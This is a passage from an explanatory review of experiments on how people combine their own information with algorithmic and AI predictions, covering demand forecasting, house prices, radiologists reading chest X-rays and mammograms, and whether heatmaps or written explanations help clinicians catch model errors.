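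A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Say that the private information typically changes the outcome by 40 units, and that a person's random errors are typically 30 units on the public data and 20 on the private information. The algorithm gives her answer as much weight as its reliability deserves. If S is the squared size of the private effect and N is the squared error in her answer, then the squared error that remains in the algorithm's prediction, apart from unpredictable noise, is

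S × N ÷ (S + N)

The typical error is 40 units without her input, about 27 with her direct forecast (N = 900 + 400), and about 18 with her adjustment (N = 400).

The benefit shrinks if she is bad at judging the private information itself. If her error on that part were 60 units instead of 20, the direct forecast would leave an error of about 34 units and the adjustment about 33. The benefit disappears if she handles the public data with perfect consistency, because the algorithm can then recover her private information equally well from either answer. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove both patterns in their own models, and also that the advantage of asking for the adjustment grows with people's random error on public information. Controlled experiments with students and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supported these predictions.

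This is close to what we would want from an overseer. Her answer contains only what she adds, so nobody can mistake it for a second independent forecast. A rater who had found only the newspaper article the model also used would report an adjustment of zero, whereas the usual question would have led her to cast a second vote for "accurate".

But a rater might answer zero either because she found nothing or because she found strong new evidence that the figure is right, such as the tram operator's own table also giving 40,000. For claims and diagnoses, where the degree of certainty matters, raters would have to report their new evidence as well as the size of the correction.

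The question also assumes that the surgeon has been told which inputs the algorithm used. If she wrongly believes that it ignores the patient's age, she will add time for a frail 85-year-old, even though the 120 minutes already account for age. She would then be counting age twice, which the question was designed to prevent.

### Reminders that changed judgments but not accuracy

Holstein and colleagues gave people much the same help as Balakrishnan and colleagues did, and found no overall gain in accuracy. Their participants predicted the sale prices of houses in an unnamed American town (Ames, Iowa). The 664 participants came from the research platform Prolific and from social media, including Facebook groups for house buyers and property investors. Each saw eight facts about a house, such as its year of construction and number of bathrooms, and a model's predicted price.

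The model was a linear regression that used five of the eight facts. Holstein and colleagues had removed the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the house's material and finish. The model's accuracy was 70%, and would have been 81% with all eight facts. To stop participants from succeeding with a rule such as "always go higher than the model", the researchers chose houses so that the missing facts would have raised the model's prediction for half of them and lowered it for the rest.

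Participants first priced 12 houses for practice and saw the actual sale price after each one. They then priced 12 more without feedback. One group was told nothing about the model's inputs. Before the practice round, a second group read a single message that named the three facts the model lacked. A third group read the same message and also saw those facts highlighted in yellow on every house, with a note that they might want to take them into account.

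The constant reminders changed how people formed their predictions. In the group that saw them, a combination of the model's prediction and the three missing facts explained participants' answers much better, leaving almost half the variation unexplained in the other groups now accounted for. This improvement came entirely from participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online. Without the reminders, many of them seem to have set the model aside and priced the houses themselves. One, who had read only the initial message, gave the model's missing information as a reason to ignore it: "The model predictions did not help my own predictions at all".

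Some experienced participants who got the constant reminders described doing something very like a private information adjustment. One started from the model's prediction, "assumed the model is taking an average stance" on the facts it lacked, and then moved the price up or down based on what those facts actually were.

Less experienced participants who saw the reminders gave more weight to the rating of material and finish, the most informative of the missing facts. This was the only significant result among the eight such effects that the researchers estimated for this group, so it could easily be due to chance.

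Neither the initial message nor the constant reminders made a statistically significant difference to how accurate the predictions were overall. In all three groups, participants' predictions were closer to the true price than the model's, by about $17,800 on average. The margin was $17,500 with no message, $15,600 with the initial message and $20,200 with constant reminders. The estimated benefit of the constant reminders was about 1.6 times its standard error, so the experiment can't rule out a modest improvement.

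The initial message on its own increased the error among less experienced participants, by an amount that only just reached significance. Holstein and colleagues suspect that it made novices distrust the model without helping them to correct it. The constant reminders appear to have prevented this, perhaps because seeing which three facts were missing from each prediction helped participants know what to be sceptical about. Making only a general announcement at the start of a job looks like the worst way to disclose a model's inputs to beginners.

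### Why one experiment found a gain and the other didn't

The most likely reason is that the house-price participants needed less help. They had 12 practice rounds in which they saw the true price, the model's prediction and all eight facts, and eight facts are few enough to scan. In every group, including the one told nothing about the model's inputs, people learned to use the bathrooms and the rating. When Holstein and colleagues asked participants afterwards how they had made their predictions, 80% mentioned at least one of the facts that the model lacked. Someone who has noticed that the model's predictions are too low for houses with good finishes has found a gap in its information, even if they can't say what is missing, so telling them about its inputs adds little.

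Few overseers get that kind of practice. A call screener may never find out whether she made the right decision about a family, and she has hundreds of data fields to consider. Holstein and colleagues expect that marking the information a model lacks would help more in such a job, because people can't discover what is missing by trial and error. Their experiment did not test this, since everyone had the same feedback and the same eight facts.

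The demand task made the private information unusually easy to find. It had only two features, so a participant who knew which of them the algorithm used also knew that everything else in front of her was private. With eight facts, she has to remember which three the model lacks. A rater or clinician usually has to work out for herself what information the model is missing.

An experiment on which Holstein and colleagues partly based their own suggests that seeing more of a model doesn't always help people use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues also had people predict home prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's internals, meaning the weight it gave to each feature, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the internals were less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes.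 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. Holstein and colleagues cite the result as one of several in which explanations led people to over-rely on a model, even when it made large errors that they might otherwise have caught.

These findings fit together if a disclosure's effect depends on where it directs attention. Every weight in a visible model concerns something the model used, so a person can spend all her effort checking the calculation, find no mistake, and never ask whether it suits a home this unusual. A message naming the inputs is quick to read, and the useful part is about what the model left out. Yellow highlighting guides attention even more directly, because it reduces the number of facts a person has to think about. This would also explain how a large number of features could make one kind of disclosure more useful and another more harmful. However,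 this interpretation draws on experiments that differed in many ways, and none of them compared a list of missing inputs with a display of the model's internals.

### When the missing input is already partly counted

An input that the model lacks may still add little to its accuracy. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, the model had no data on the type of heating, which is one of the best single predictors of a house's price in Ames. Adding it raised the model's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for the rating of material and finish. The model already had the year of construction and other facts that tend to go with particular kinds of heating, so its predictions reflected most of the information in the heating type.

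A variation on the demand task shows the danger. Suppose that the private feature tends to rise with the public one, so that products with a public feature of 50 have a private feature of 80 on average. The forecasts of an algorithm trained on past sales would reflect this pattern even if the private feature was not an input. It would forecast 271, because the usual private feature of 80 adds 60 units to the 211. If this product's private feature is 100, the right adjustment is 0.75 × 20, or 15 units, which gives 286. A participant who has been told that the algorithm does not use the private feature may add the full 75 and answer 346. Her answer would be 60 units too high, while the algorithm's forecast was 15 units too low.

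So the correct adjustment depends on how far the private information differs from what one would expect given the model's inputs. The house-price participant who assumed an average stance understood this. Seeing a list of inputs doesn't teach people this, and by drawing attention to everything the model lacks, the list could lead them to count some of that information twice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found a similar error among radiologists, who treated their own information and the AI's predictions as statistically independent.

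Holstein and colleagues saw no such double-counting in their final round, but the practice may have prevented it. During practice, less experienced participants who had read about the missing inputs tried to use the heating. They stopped after feedback had given them a chance to learn that it didn't help. Afterwards, only 4% of all participants said they had taken it into account, compared with 62% for bathrooms. Ten of the 12 practice houses had the same heating, which made it easy to dismiss. An overseer without feedback wouldn't be corrected in this way, and the designer of her software often couldn't warn her either, because finding out whether a missing input is redundant requires data on it, and the lack of data is often why the model doesn't use it.

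In both experiments, the private information also appeared as a value on a screen. A teacher's sense that a pupil has given up, or a physician's impression of a patient's mood, does not come in that form, and people may use such knowledge well without being able to state it. Holstein and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who had to write down their criteria shifted towards ones that were easier to express but less reliable. Requiring an explicit adjustment in minutes or dollars could have the same effect. Holstein and colleagues also warn that reminding people to consider such impressions may strengthen existing biases, for instance if a physician reads emotions less accurately in patients from social and cultural backgrounds unlike her own.

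## Do radiologists stop double-counting when told what the AI looked at?

In the demand and house-price experiments, participants only had to add information the algorithm lacked. A radiologist working with an AI model also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice, because her judgment and the model's prediction are based on the same X-ray. If the model's prediction reflects a shadow she has already noticed, it shouldn't change her mind.

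Agarwal and colleagues tested how well professional radiologists avoid double-counting. They told every participant that the AI used only the X-ray. Even so, the model of behaviour that best fits the data in the August 2026 version of their paper assumes that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

### What the radiologists saw and were told

The 227 participants read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. Most participants worked for companies that read images remotely for hospitals, and about 60% had used radiology AI before. For each possible condition, they used a slider to estimate its probability and said whether they would treat it or follow it up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: abnormalities of the heart and central chest, and airspace opacity, where something other than air seems to fill part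 of the lung.

The AI was CheXpert, an image model that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It gave a probability for each condition. These were the model's real predictions, whereas some trials deliberately give clinicians wrong advice.

Agarwal and colleagues varied whether participants saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history is private information in this experiment because the algorithm didn't use it. It can settle questions that the image leaves open. For example, an opacity could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely. Without a cough, blood becomes more plausible, and so does cancer.

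The experiment had three designs, each covering a weakness in the others:

- In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. Memory could not affect their answers, but nobody could observe how one person's reading of one X-ray changed when the AI's prediction appeared.
- In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Their answers moved towards predictions they could see, but not towards ones from earlier sessions, which suggests that they had forgotten those.
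- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

The instructions stated that the tool "uses only the X-ray image" and did not incorporate the clinical history. One of the true-or-false questions that followed covered this point, and participants had to answer it correctly before starting. They also saw figures on the algorithm's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its predictions. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Most hospitals probably couldn't tell radiologists more about a tool's inputs in an introductory session.

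### No gain on average

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored the readings against the judgment of a panel of five experienced chest specialists. They counted a condition as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. A reading's error is the absolute difference between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict (1 for present, 0 for absent). When radiologists saw only the X-ray, their average error was 0.226.

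Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' answers about 18% closer to those predictions, so they were not ignoring the AI. But their error did not fall. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.003, smaller than its standard error of 0.004. The AI alone matched the panel better than 78% of participants did, so most of them would have been more accurate if they had copied it.

Clinical history reduced the error by 0.009, or 4%. It helped about as much with the AI's prediction on the screen as without it, so there is no sign that radiologists stopped using this private information once they saw the prediction. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that they used it somewhat less.

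The readings radiologists made from the X-ray and the patient's history, before seeing any AI output, also contained information the AI lacked. A common measure of accuracy is the chance of giving a higher probability to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. The AI scored 0.85 on this measure, and a statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' readings scored 0.88. The benefit disappeared when the radiologists combined the two themselves.

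The average effect is zero because gains and losses cancel out. Radiologists improved when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely, and did worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. They also improved on cases where they had first been unsure, and did worse where they had been confident that nothing was wrong. This second comparison is less reliable, because someone who reads an X-ray twice will sometimes move away from an extreme first answer even without an AI.

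### Two mistakes in one equation

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues use an equation that the economist David Grether developed to describe how people revise their beliefs:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × strength of the AI's evidence + d × log-odds before

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the AI makes this prediction when the condition is present and the probability that it does so when the condition is absent. The radiologist gives weight b to the AI's evidence and weight d to her own reading. If she reasons perfectly, both weights are 1, and she judges the strength of the AI's evidence given what she has already seen.

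A radiologist can make two separate mistakes. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. She can also misjudge the strength of the evidence by double-counting, which means judging the AI's prediction as if she had never seen the X-ray herself. They call this signal dependence neglect.

Suppose that 15% of patients have an opacity. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 30%. The AI has detected only the same shadow and also gives 30%. Its estimate tells her nothing new, so she should stay at 30%. But if she forgets that the AI's estimate is based on the same X-ray, she will compare its 30% with the usual 15% and treat it as new evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.4. If she gave that evidence full weight, she would end up at 51%.

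Agarwal and colleagues estimate b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. With those weights, she ends up at about 37%, which can still change what she does. The median participant's choices implied that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed condition. If she weighs them the same way, she should follow up whenever the probability is above one third, which means following up at 37% but not at her own 30%.

Double-counting can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. If the AI usually gives 45% for a shadow like the one she sees, a prediction of 30% is a reason to lower her estimate, but she will still raise it. In the experiment, radiologists also raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas someone who reasoned perfectly would have lowered them.

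Giving the AI too little weight does less harm. Suppose the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, and this evidence should triple the odds, moving her from 30% to 56%. If b is only 0.26 and d is 1, she moves to 36%, which is still enough for a follow-up. If b is 0.1, she reaches 32% and makes the same decision she would have made alone. She may lose the benefit of the AI's help, but her decision is never worse than it would have been without it.

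That guarantee holds only if d is exactly 1. With the estimated d of 0.88, a radiologist's probability of 32% would rise to 34% even if the AI's prediction carried no evidence, crossing the threshold for a follow-up. Giving the AI too much weight can also lead to worse decisions. In the fitted models, double-counting could reproduce the losses in the uncertain range, but underweighting the AI could not.

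To check this, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings into three groups by how double-counting would affect them. The table shows how the AI's prediction changed the average error in each group, and how it would have changed the error of someone who reasoned perfectly. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Effect of double-counting | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change with perfect reasoning |
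|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by group size, the actual changes in error come to almost exactly zero. With perfect reasoning, the error would have fallen by about 0.077, or roughly a third.

### How firm is the evidence for double-counting?

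Agarwal and colleagues did not observe double-counting directly, but inferred it by comparing three versions of the equation. One assumes that radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, and the other two assume that they allow for it. The first fits far better, scoring 3 against 32 and 29 on a statistic that measures how badly a version misses the patterns in the data. They had reached the same conclusion in the November 2025 version of the paper, using a different statistical technique to estimate what a perfect reasoner would believe. But they did not register this comparison in advance, and even the best-fitting equation predicts much smaller gains and losses than those in the table.

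They also tested whether radiologists report the higher of the two probabilities, their own or the AI's, because fear of liability makes them reluctant to rule anything out. That would explain the increases in the middle range, but not why radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI confidently ruled out a condition.

The finding that radiologists underweight the AI relative to themselves is less certain, because it depends on taking their stated probabilities at face value. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted those probabilities to match how often the panel found the condition before fitting the model, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, making the two weights almost equal. The version with double-counting still fitted best, though all three versions fitted much worse than before.

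The panel is another weak point, because the specialists saw the same X-rays and clinical histories as the participants. If a note about a cough misled both groups, the experiment would count a wrong reading as correct. Clinical history no longer reduced the error when Agarwal and colleagues instead compared readings with the consensus of other participants who had seen only the X-ray. This is partly to be expected, since participants get no credit under that standard for findings that only the history reveals. Still, the 4% gain shows closer agreement with specialists who had read the same notes, not necessarily better diagnoses.

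The AI's ranking also depends on the standard. Judged against the consensus of other participants, it was more accurate than 43% to 48% of radiologists, rather than 78%. That consensus may favour the participants because they probably share some habits. The lack of an average gain from AI help depends less on the standard. Across the alternatives, the effect ranged from a very small improvement to a clear worsening.

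The experiment's main limitation on the question of disclosure is that every participant was told what the AI had looked at. Without a comparison group that wasn't told, it can't show whether the information helped. Radiologists might have double-counted more without it, or used the clinical history less. The results do suggest that telling radiologists accurately what the AI looked at, and confirming this with a test question, is not enough to prevent double-counting.

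Telling radiologists that the AI saw only the X-ray might not be enough to stop double-counting. It lets them know that the AI lacked the clinical history, and they did use the history. But it gives them little idea of how much of the AI's prediction to discount. The AI may have reacted to the shadow that a radiologist noticed or to something near the heart that she overlooked, and in both cases it used only the X-ray. To discount correctly, she would need to know what in the image produced the prediction, or at least what the AI usually predicts for X-rays that look like this one to her. Even then she might still fail, since Hossain and Okui's participants failed to correct for shared errors even when they knew the exact correlation.

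### Guessing ages from photographs

An experiment from July 2026 comes closer to the missing comparison. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces. Participants stated the probability that each person was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, which here means the unknown way the AI arrives at its advice.

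Half of the participants received no information about the AI. The other half learned who had developed it, how often it was right (overall and for each age group), and that it used only the image. The two groups revised their answers in much the same way, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly.

This is only weak evidence about input disclosure. Participants were told about the AI's inputs together with its accuracy figures, and they had no information the AI lacked, since they too had only the photograph. As in the radiology study, though, a general description of an AI did little to change how people combined its advice with their own judgment.

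The age experiment also shows that we can't infer much about shared evidence from shared inputs. Participants and the AI looked at identical photographs, yet their judgments agreed only 62.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.23. Someone who assumed complete overlap because the AI "used only the image" would have ignored most of the useful information in its advice. The AI was right 76% of the time, while participants were right 62% before seeing its advice and 66% after.

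People seem to underweight the AI outside radiology too. Participants left their answer unchanged in 79% of cases, and when Kovach and colleagues fitted the log-odds equation, the AI's advice again had a lower weight than people's own judgment (0.51 against 0.78).

However, the equation itself fit these participants poorly. It implies that people near 50% should move most and people who are almost certain should barely move, but the participants did the reverse. Those who had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less, and then saw the AI disagree, moved from an average of 2.5% to 32%. Those whose estimates were just on the other side of 50% from the AI's moved by only about eight percentage points.

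A simpler rule fits people's answers better than the log-odds equation. People keep their answer if it already agrees with the AI, and otherwise move part of the way towards 50%. With the estimated weights, someone at 10% who hears "over 21" moves to about 32%. This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation, compared with 42% for the equation. The equation still described about a third of individuals better than a more flexible version of the rule did.

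The simpler rule could matter for the radiology findings, which depend on the log-odds equation. When Kovach and colleagues re-analysed the radiologists' data, they found suggestive signs of the same pattern for the AI's more confident predictions. But radiologists see a probability, not just a recommendation, and Agarwal and colleagues found that a more flexible equation gave almost the same results as their own. Kovach and colleagues' experiment also was not designed to test for double-counting. Their main version of the equation assumes it, so the experiment can't show whether people in other settings double-count as radiologists appear to.

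### Dividing the cases instead

If radiologists can't combine the AI's evidence with their own, a hospital could stop asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues use only the AI's prediction for each X-ray to calculate whether it should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They weigh the cost of wrong decisions against the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10 per patient. AI help made radiologists about 4% slower.

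Very few cases end up with a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. When the AI confidently rules out a condition, seeing its prediction makes radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone is more accurate than radiologists with its help. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, and they do best without seeing its prediction.

The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of missing a condition. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If the cost is very high, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the most accurate division would reduce the harm from wrong decisions and also save $4.90 per patient.

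If radiologists reasoned perfectly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Even then, at a cost of $10,000 per miss, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because paying a radiologist to review them wouldn't change the decision.

As in the demand task, you can't tell from the AI's confidence which cases depend on private information. On average the AI still does better on the X-rays it confidently calls clear, but a hospital could reduce the risk by also using patients' histories to decide which cases go to a radiologist. For instance, it could send a radiologist every patient with certain abnormal laboratory results.

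In later work, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to find the best division without modelling how people reason. It requires only one curve, V(x), the share of cases people get right when they see that the AI's probability of "true" is x. They call this curve a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, nothing else about human behaviour affects which policy is best.

Comparing the curve with the accuracy of following the AI shows who should decide. If the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, following it would be right 90% of the time. If people who see that figure are right only 80% of the time, the AI should decide. But if people are right 70% of the time when the AI gives 55%, they should decide. The shape of the curve also shows whether to tell people the exact probability or something vaguer.

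Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tried this on fact-checking, where databases of verified answers make a panel unnecessary. They estimated the curve in one experiment, used it to predict the accuracy of five policies, and tested all five in a second experiment. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. When people had to make every decision, seeing the AI's probability made them significantly more accurate, which it had not done for the radiologists. A three-level display worked about as well as the exact probability.

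The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told, which can be false when their evidence overlaps with the AI's. Suppose a person has the same evidence as the AI. If the AI reports 50% because that evidence is inconclusive, she will be right half the time. But the designer might also have the AI report 50% to hide a certain prediction, which is equally likely to be "true" or "false". She then has the same decisive evidence and is always right, even though she is still told 50%.

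In the fact-checking experiment, people's judgments correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20), given the true answer. Radiologists' readings correlated highly with CheXpert's predictions, so a curve estimated from X-rays might predict the results of new policies less well.

Because the curve describes people and not the AI, it can be used to estimate what a better model would change. The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy would pass far fewer statements to people than before, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

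An unaided radiologist would probably also outperform a stronger image model than CheXpert on fewer X-rays. That model still wouldn't have information about the patient's cough. A model given the clinical history as well would have that information, but the radiologist would then have to avoid double-counting the history too, because both would be using it.

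## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes?

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment knew what kind of data the AI used, but not why it gave a patient a particular probability. Many medical AI tools offer a reason for each prediction, such as a highlighted region of the image or a paragraph of text. A clinician who sees a bad reason could reject the prediction. To test whether clinicians do this, researchers have to give them some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but it included only cases in which the advice was correct.

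### Heatmaps from a biased model

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes an experiment that did include wrong advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the experiment in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

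Participants diagnosed two patients on their own and six with a model's ratings. The ratings for three of those six came from a standard model, and the rest came from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased. One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older.

Half of the participants also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. Some of the biased models' heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

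Alone, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with the model's help.

| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by only about two points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have prevented more than half of the harm or none of it.

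The clinicians had plenty of information besides the X-ray, enough to reach 73% accuracy without help. They did worse with a biased model, so they must have given up some correct answers that they would have reached alone.

Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it means. Colour over the bones looks odd, but the clinician has to work out for herself that thin bones are a sign of age and that the model may be using age as a shortcut to predict pneumonia. She could just as easily decide that the heatmap is a bit imprecise and that the model was using the lung next to the bone.

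### What a highlighted region leaves out

Most mistakes would be harder to see than that one, because the heatmap would highlight the right region. Suppose the model labels a scan as pneumonia and the heatmap covers a cloudy patch in the lung. The heatmap looks reassuring because the patch is relevant, but it would look the same if the patch were blood and the diagnosis wrong. The heatmap also can't show that the patient has no cough, because the model wasn't given that information.

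Lists of influential variables have the same gap. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024), nurses and doctors at two Brisbane hospitals said that a score that warns them when a patient may be deteriorating leaves out existing conditions, medications and earlier readings. Some people with chronic lung disease always have low oxygen levels. If the software listed "low oxygen" as the main reason for an alert, the list would be accurate, but the doctor would still have to find out that this reading is normal for this patient.

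When a model overlooks something, there is no highlighted region to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study that Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten professional mammogram readers read 60 cases on their own and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that outlines suspicious regions and scores each out of 100.

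In the 14 cancer cases that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked around these images slightly less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. But when the tool marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39% of the mammograms, up from 21% without it. The readers always used the tool in the second round, so practice could explain some of this improvement, but it can hardly explain why they missed more cancers.

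A reader can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but when a mark is missing, she has nothing to examine and may assume the region is clear. A list of sources has the same weakness when it leaves one out.

Heatmaps also often add little to clinicians' accuracy across all cases, whether the model was right or wrong. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

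### Wrong ratings on mammograms

Experience only partly protects clinicians from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast images. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

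When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

These figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a hospital. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated and that the ten correct ratings at the start served to establish its credibility. The figures also compare different mammograms rather than the same ones read with and without help, so some of the 12 may have been harder to read.

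The radiologists had some information about the basis of the ratings. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes an interface with a heatmap that could be turned on or off. Having the heatmap available didn't prevent the errors, but every group had it, so there might have been more errors without it. Dratsch suggests other safeguards that the experiment didn't test, such as showing the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

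A more recent experiment gives the best evidence in favour of heatmaps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. The radiologists read them first without AI, then with an AI's ratings, and finally with the ratings and heatmaps. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had moved 30% of the ratings up or down by one category.

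When the radiologists saw an altered rating before making their own decision, they followed it 36% of the time without a heatmap and 18% with one. When they saw the altered rating after deciding, they changed a correct answer to match it 34% of the time without a heatmap and 17% with one. The least experienced radiologists improved the most.

That is a large effect, and it conflicts with Jabbour's result. It is uncertain, though, because the study had only six radiologists, and they saw the heatmaps in the last round, after they had read every mammogram twice and had a chance to learn that the AI's ratings were unreliable.

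How the researchers created the errors may matter more. They changed the rating on the screen, but the heatmap presumably still came from the AI's original analysis. A radiologist might therefore have noticed that a "suspicious" rating didn't match a heatmap showing nothing of interest. When a model makes its own mistake, as Jabbour's biased models did, the rating and the heatmap come from the same faulty analysis, so there may be no mismatch to notice.

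### Written reasons from language models

A language model can explain its diagnosis in words, which are easier to understand than patches of colour. They may also be more persuasive.

*AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues) tested this with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student estimated the probabilities of possible diagnoses for 15 real cases, saw advice from GPT-4, and then revised the estimates. The advice was correct 73.4% of the time. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw an explanation linking the diagnosis to the patient's symptoms.

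Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Students who saw explanations revised their estimates as if the AI had an 88% chance of being right when its advice was right, and a 79% chance when it was wrong. They trusted the wrong advice a little less, but in both cases they trusted the AI more than its real accuracy justified. The effects were largest for students who had been unsure of the diagnosis, at about 14 points in either direction.

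Khanna and colleagues put the average benefit of explanations at 3.2 points, which appears to leave out the harm from wrong advice. Weighting both effects by how often they occurred gives a benefit of (0.734 × 4.3) − (0.266 × 4.6), or about 1.9 points.

With effects of this size, explanations improve average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. With a newer model that is right 95% of the time, explanations would look very good on average, even if they still made each error harder to catch. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether clinicians are checking the model's work.

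Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

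Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for wrong advice don't support that explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted the diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who saw a bare diagnosis adopted it 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. The difference was larger for correct advice, which radiologists followed 91% to 94% of the time with reasoning and 81% to 90% without.

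GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so part of the advantage came from better advice. The reasoning had no significant effect when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured it. The reasoning may well have helped radiologists to recognise good advice, but there is little sign that it helped them to recognise bad advice. Each format had only four or five wrong diagnoses, and these differed between formats, so the experiment couldn't establish whether it did.

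Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses adopted a wrong first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, which is surprising because the alternatives could have reminded them that the first one might be wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of possibilities that aren't on it. A list of sources might have the same effect on a rater.

Clinicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tests whether wrong suggestions mislead doctors trained to work with a language model. The trial had 44 participants in Pakistan, according to Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*. The doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors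 into the suggestions for three of the cases.

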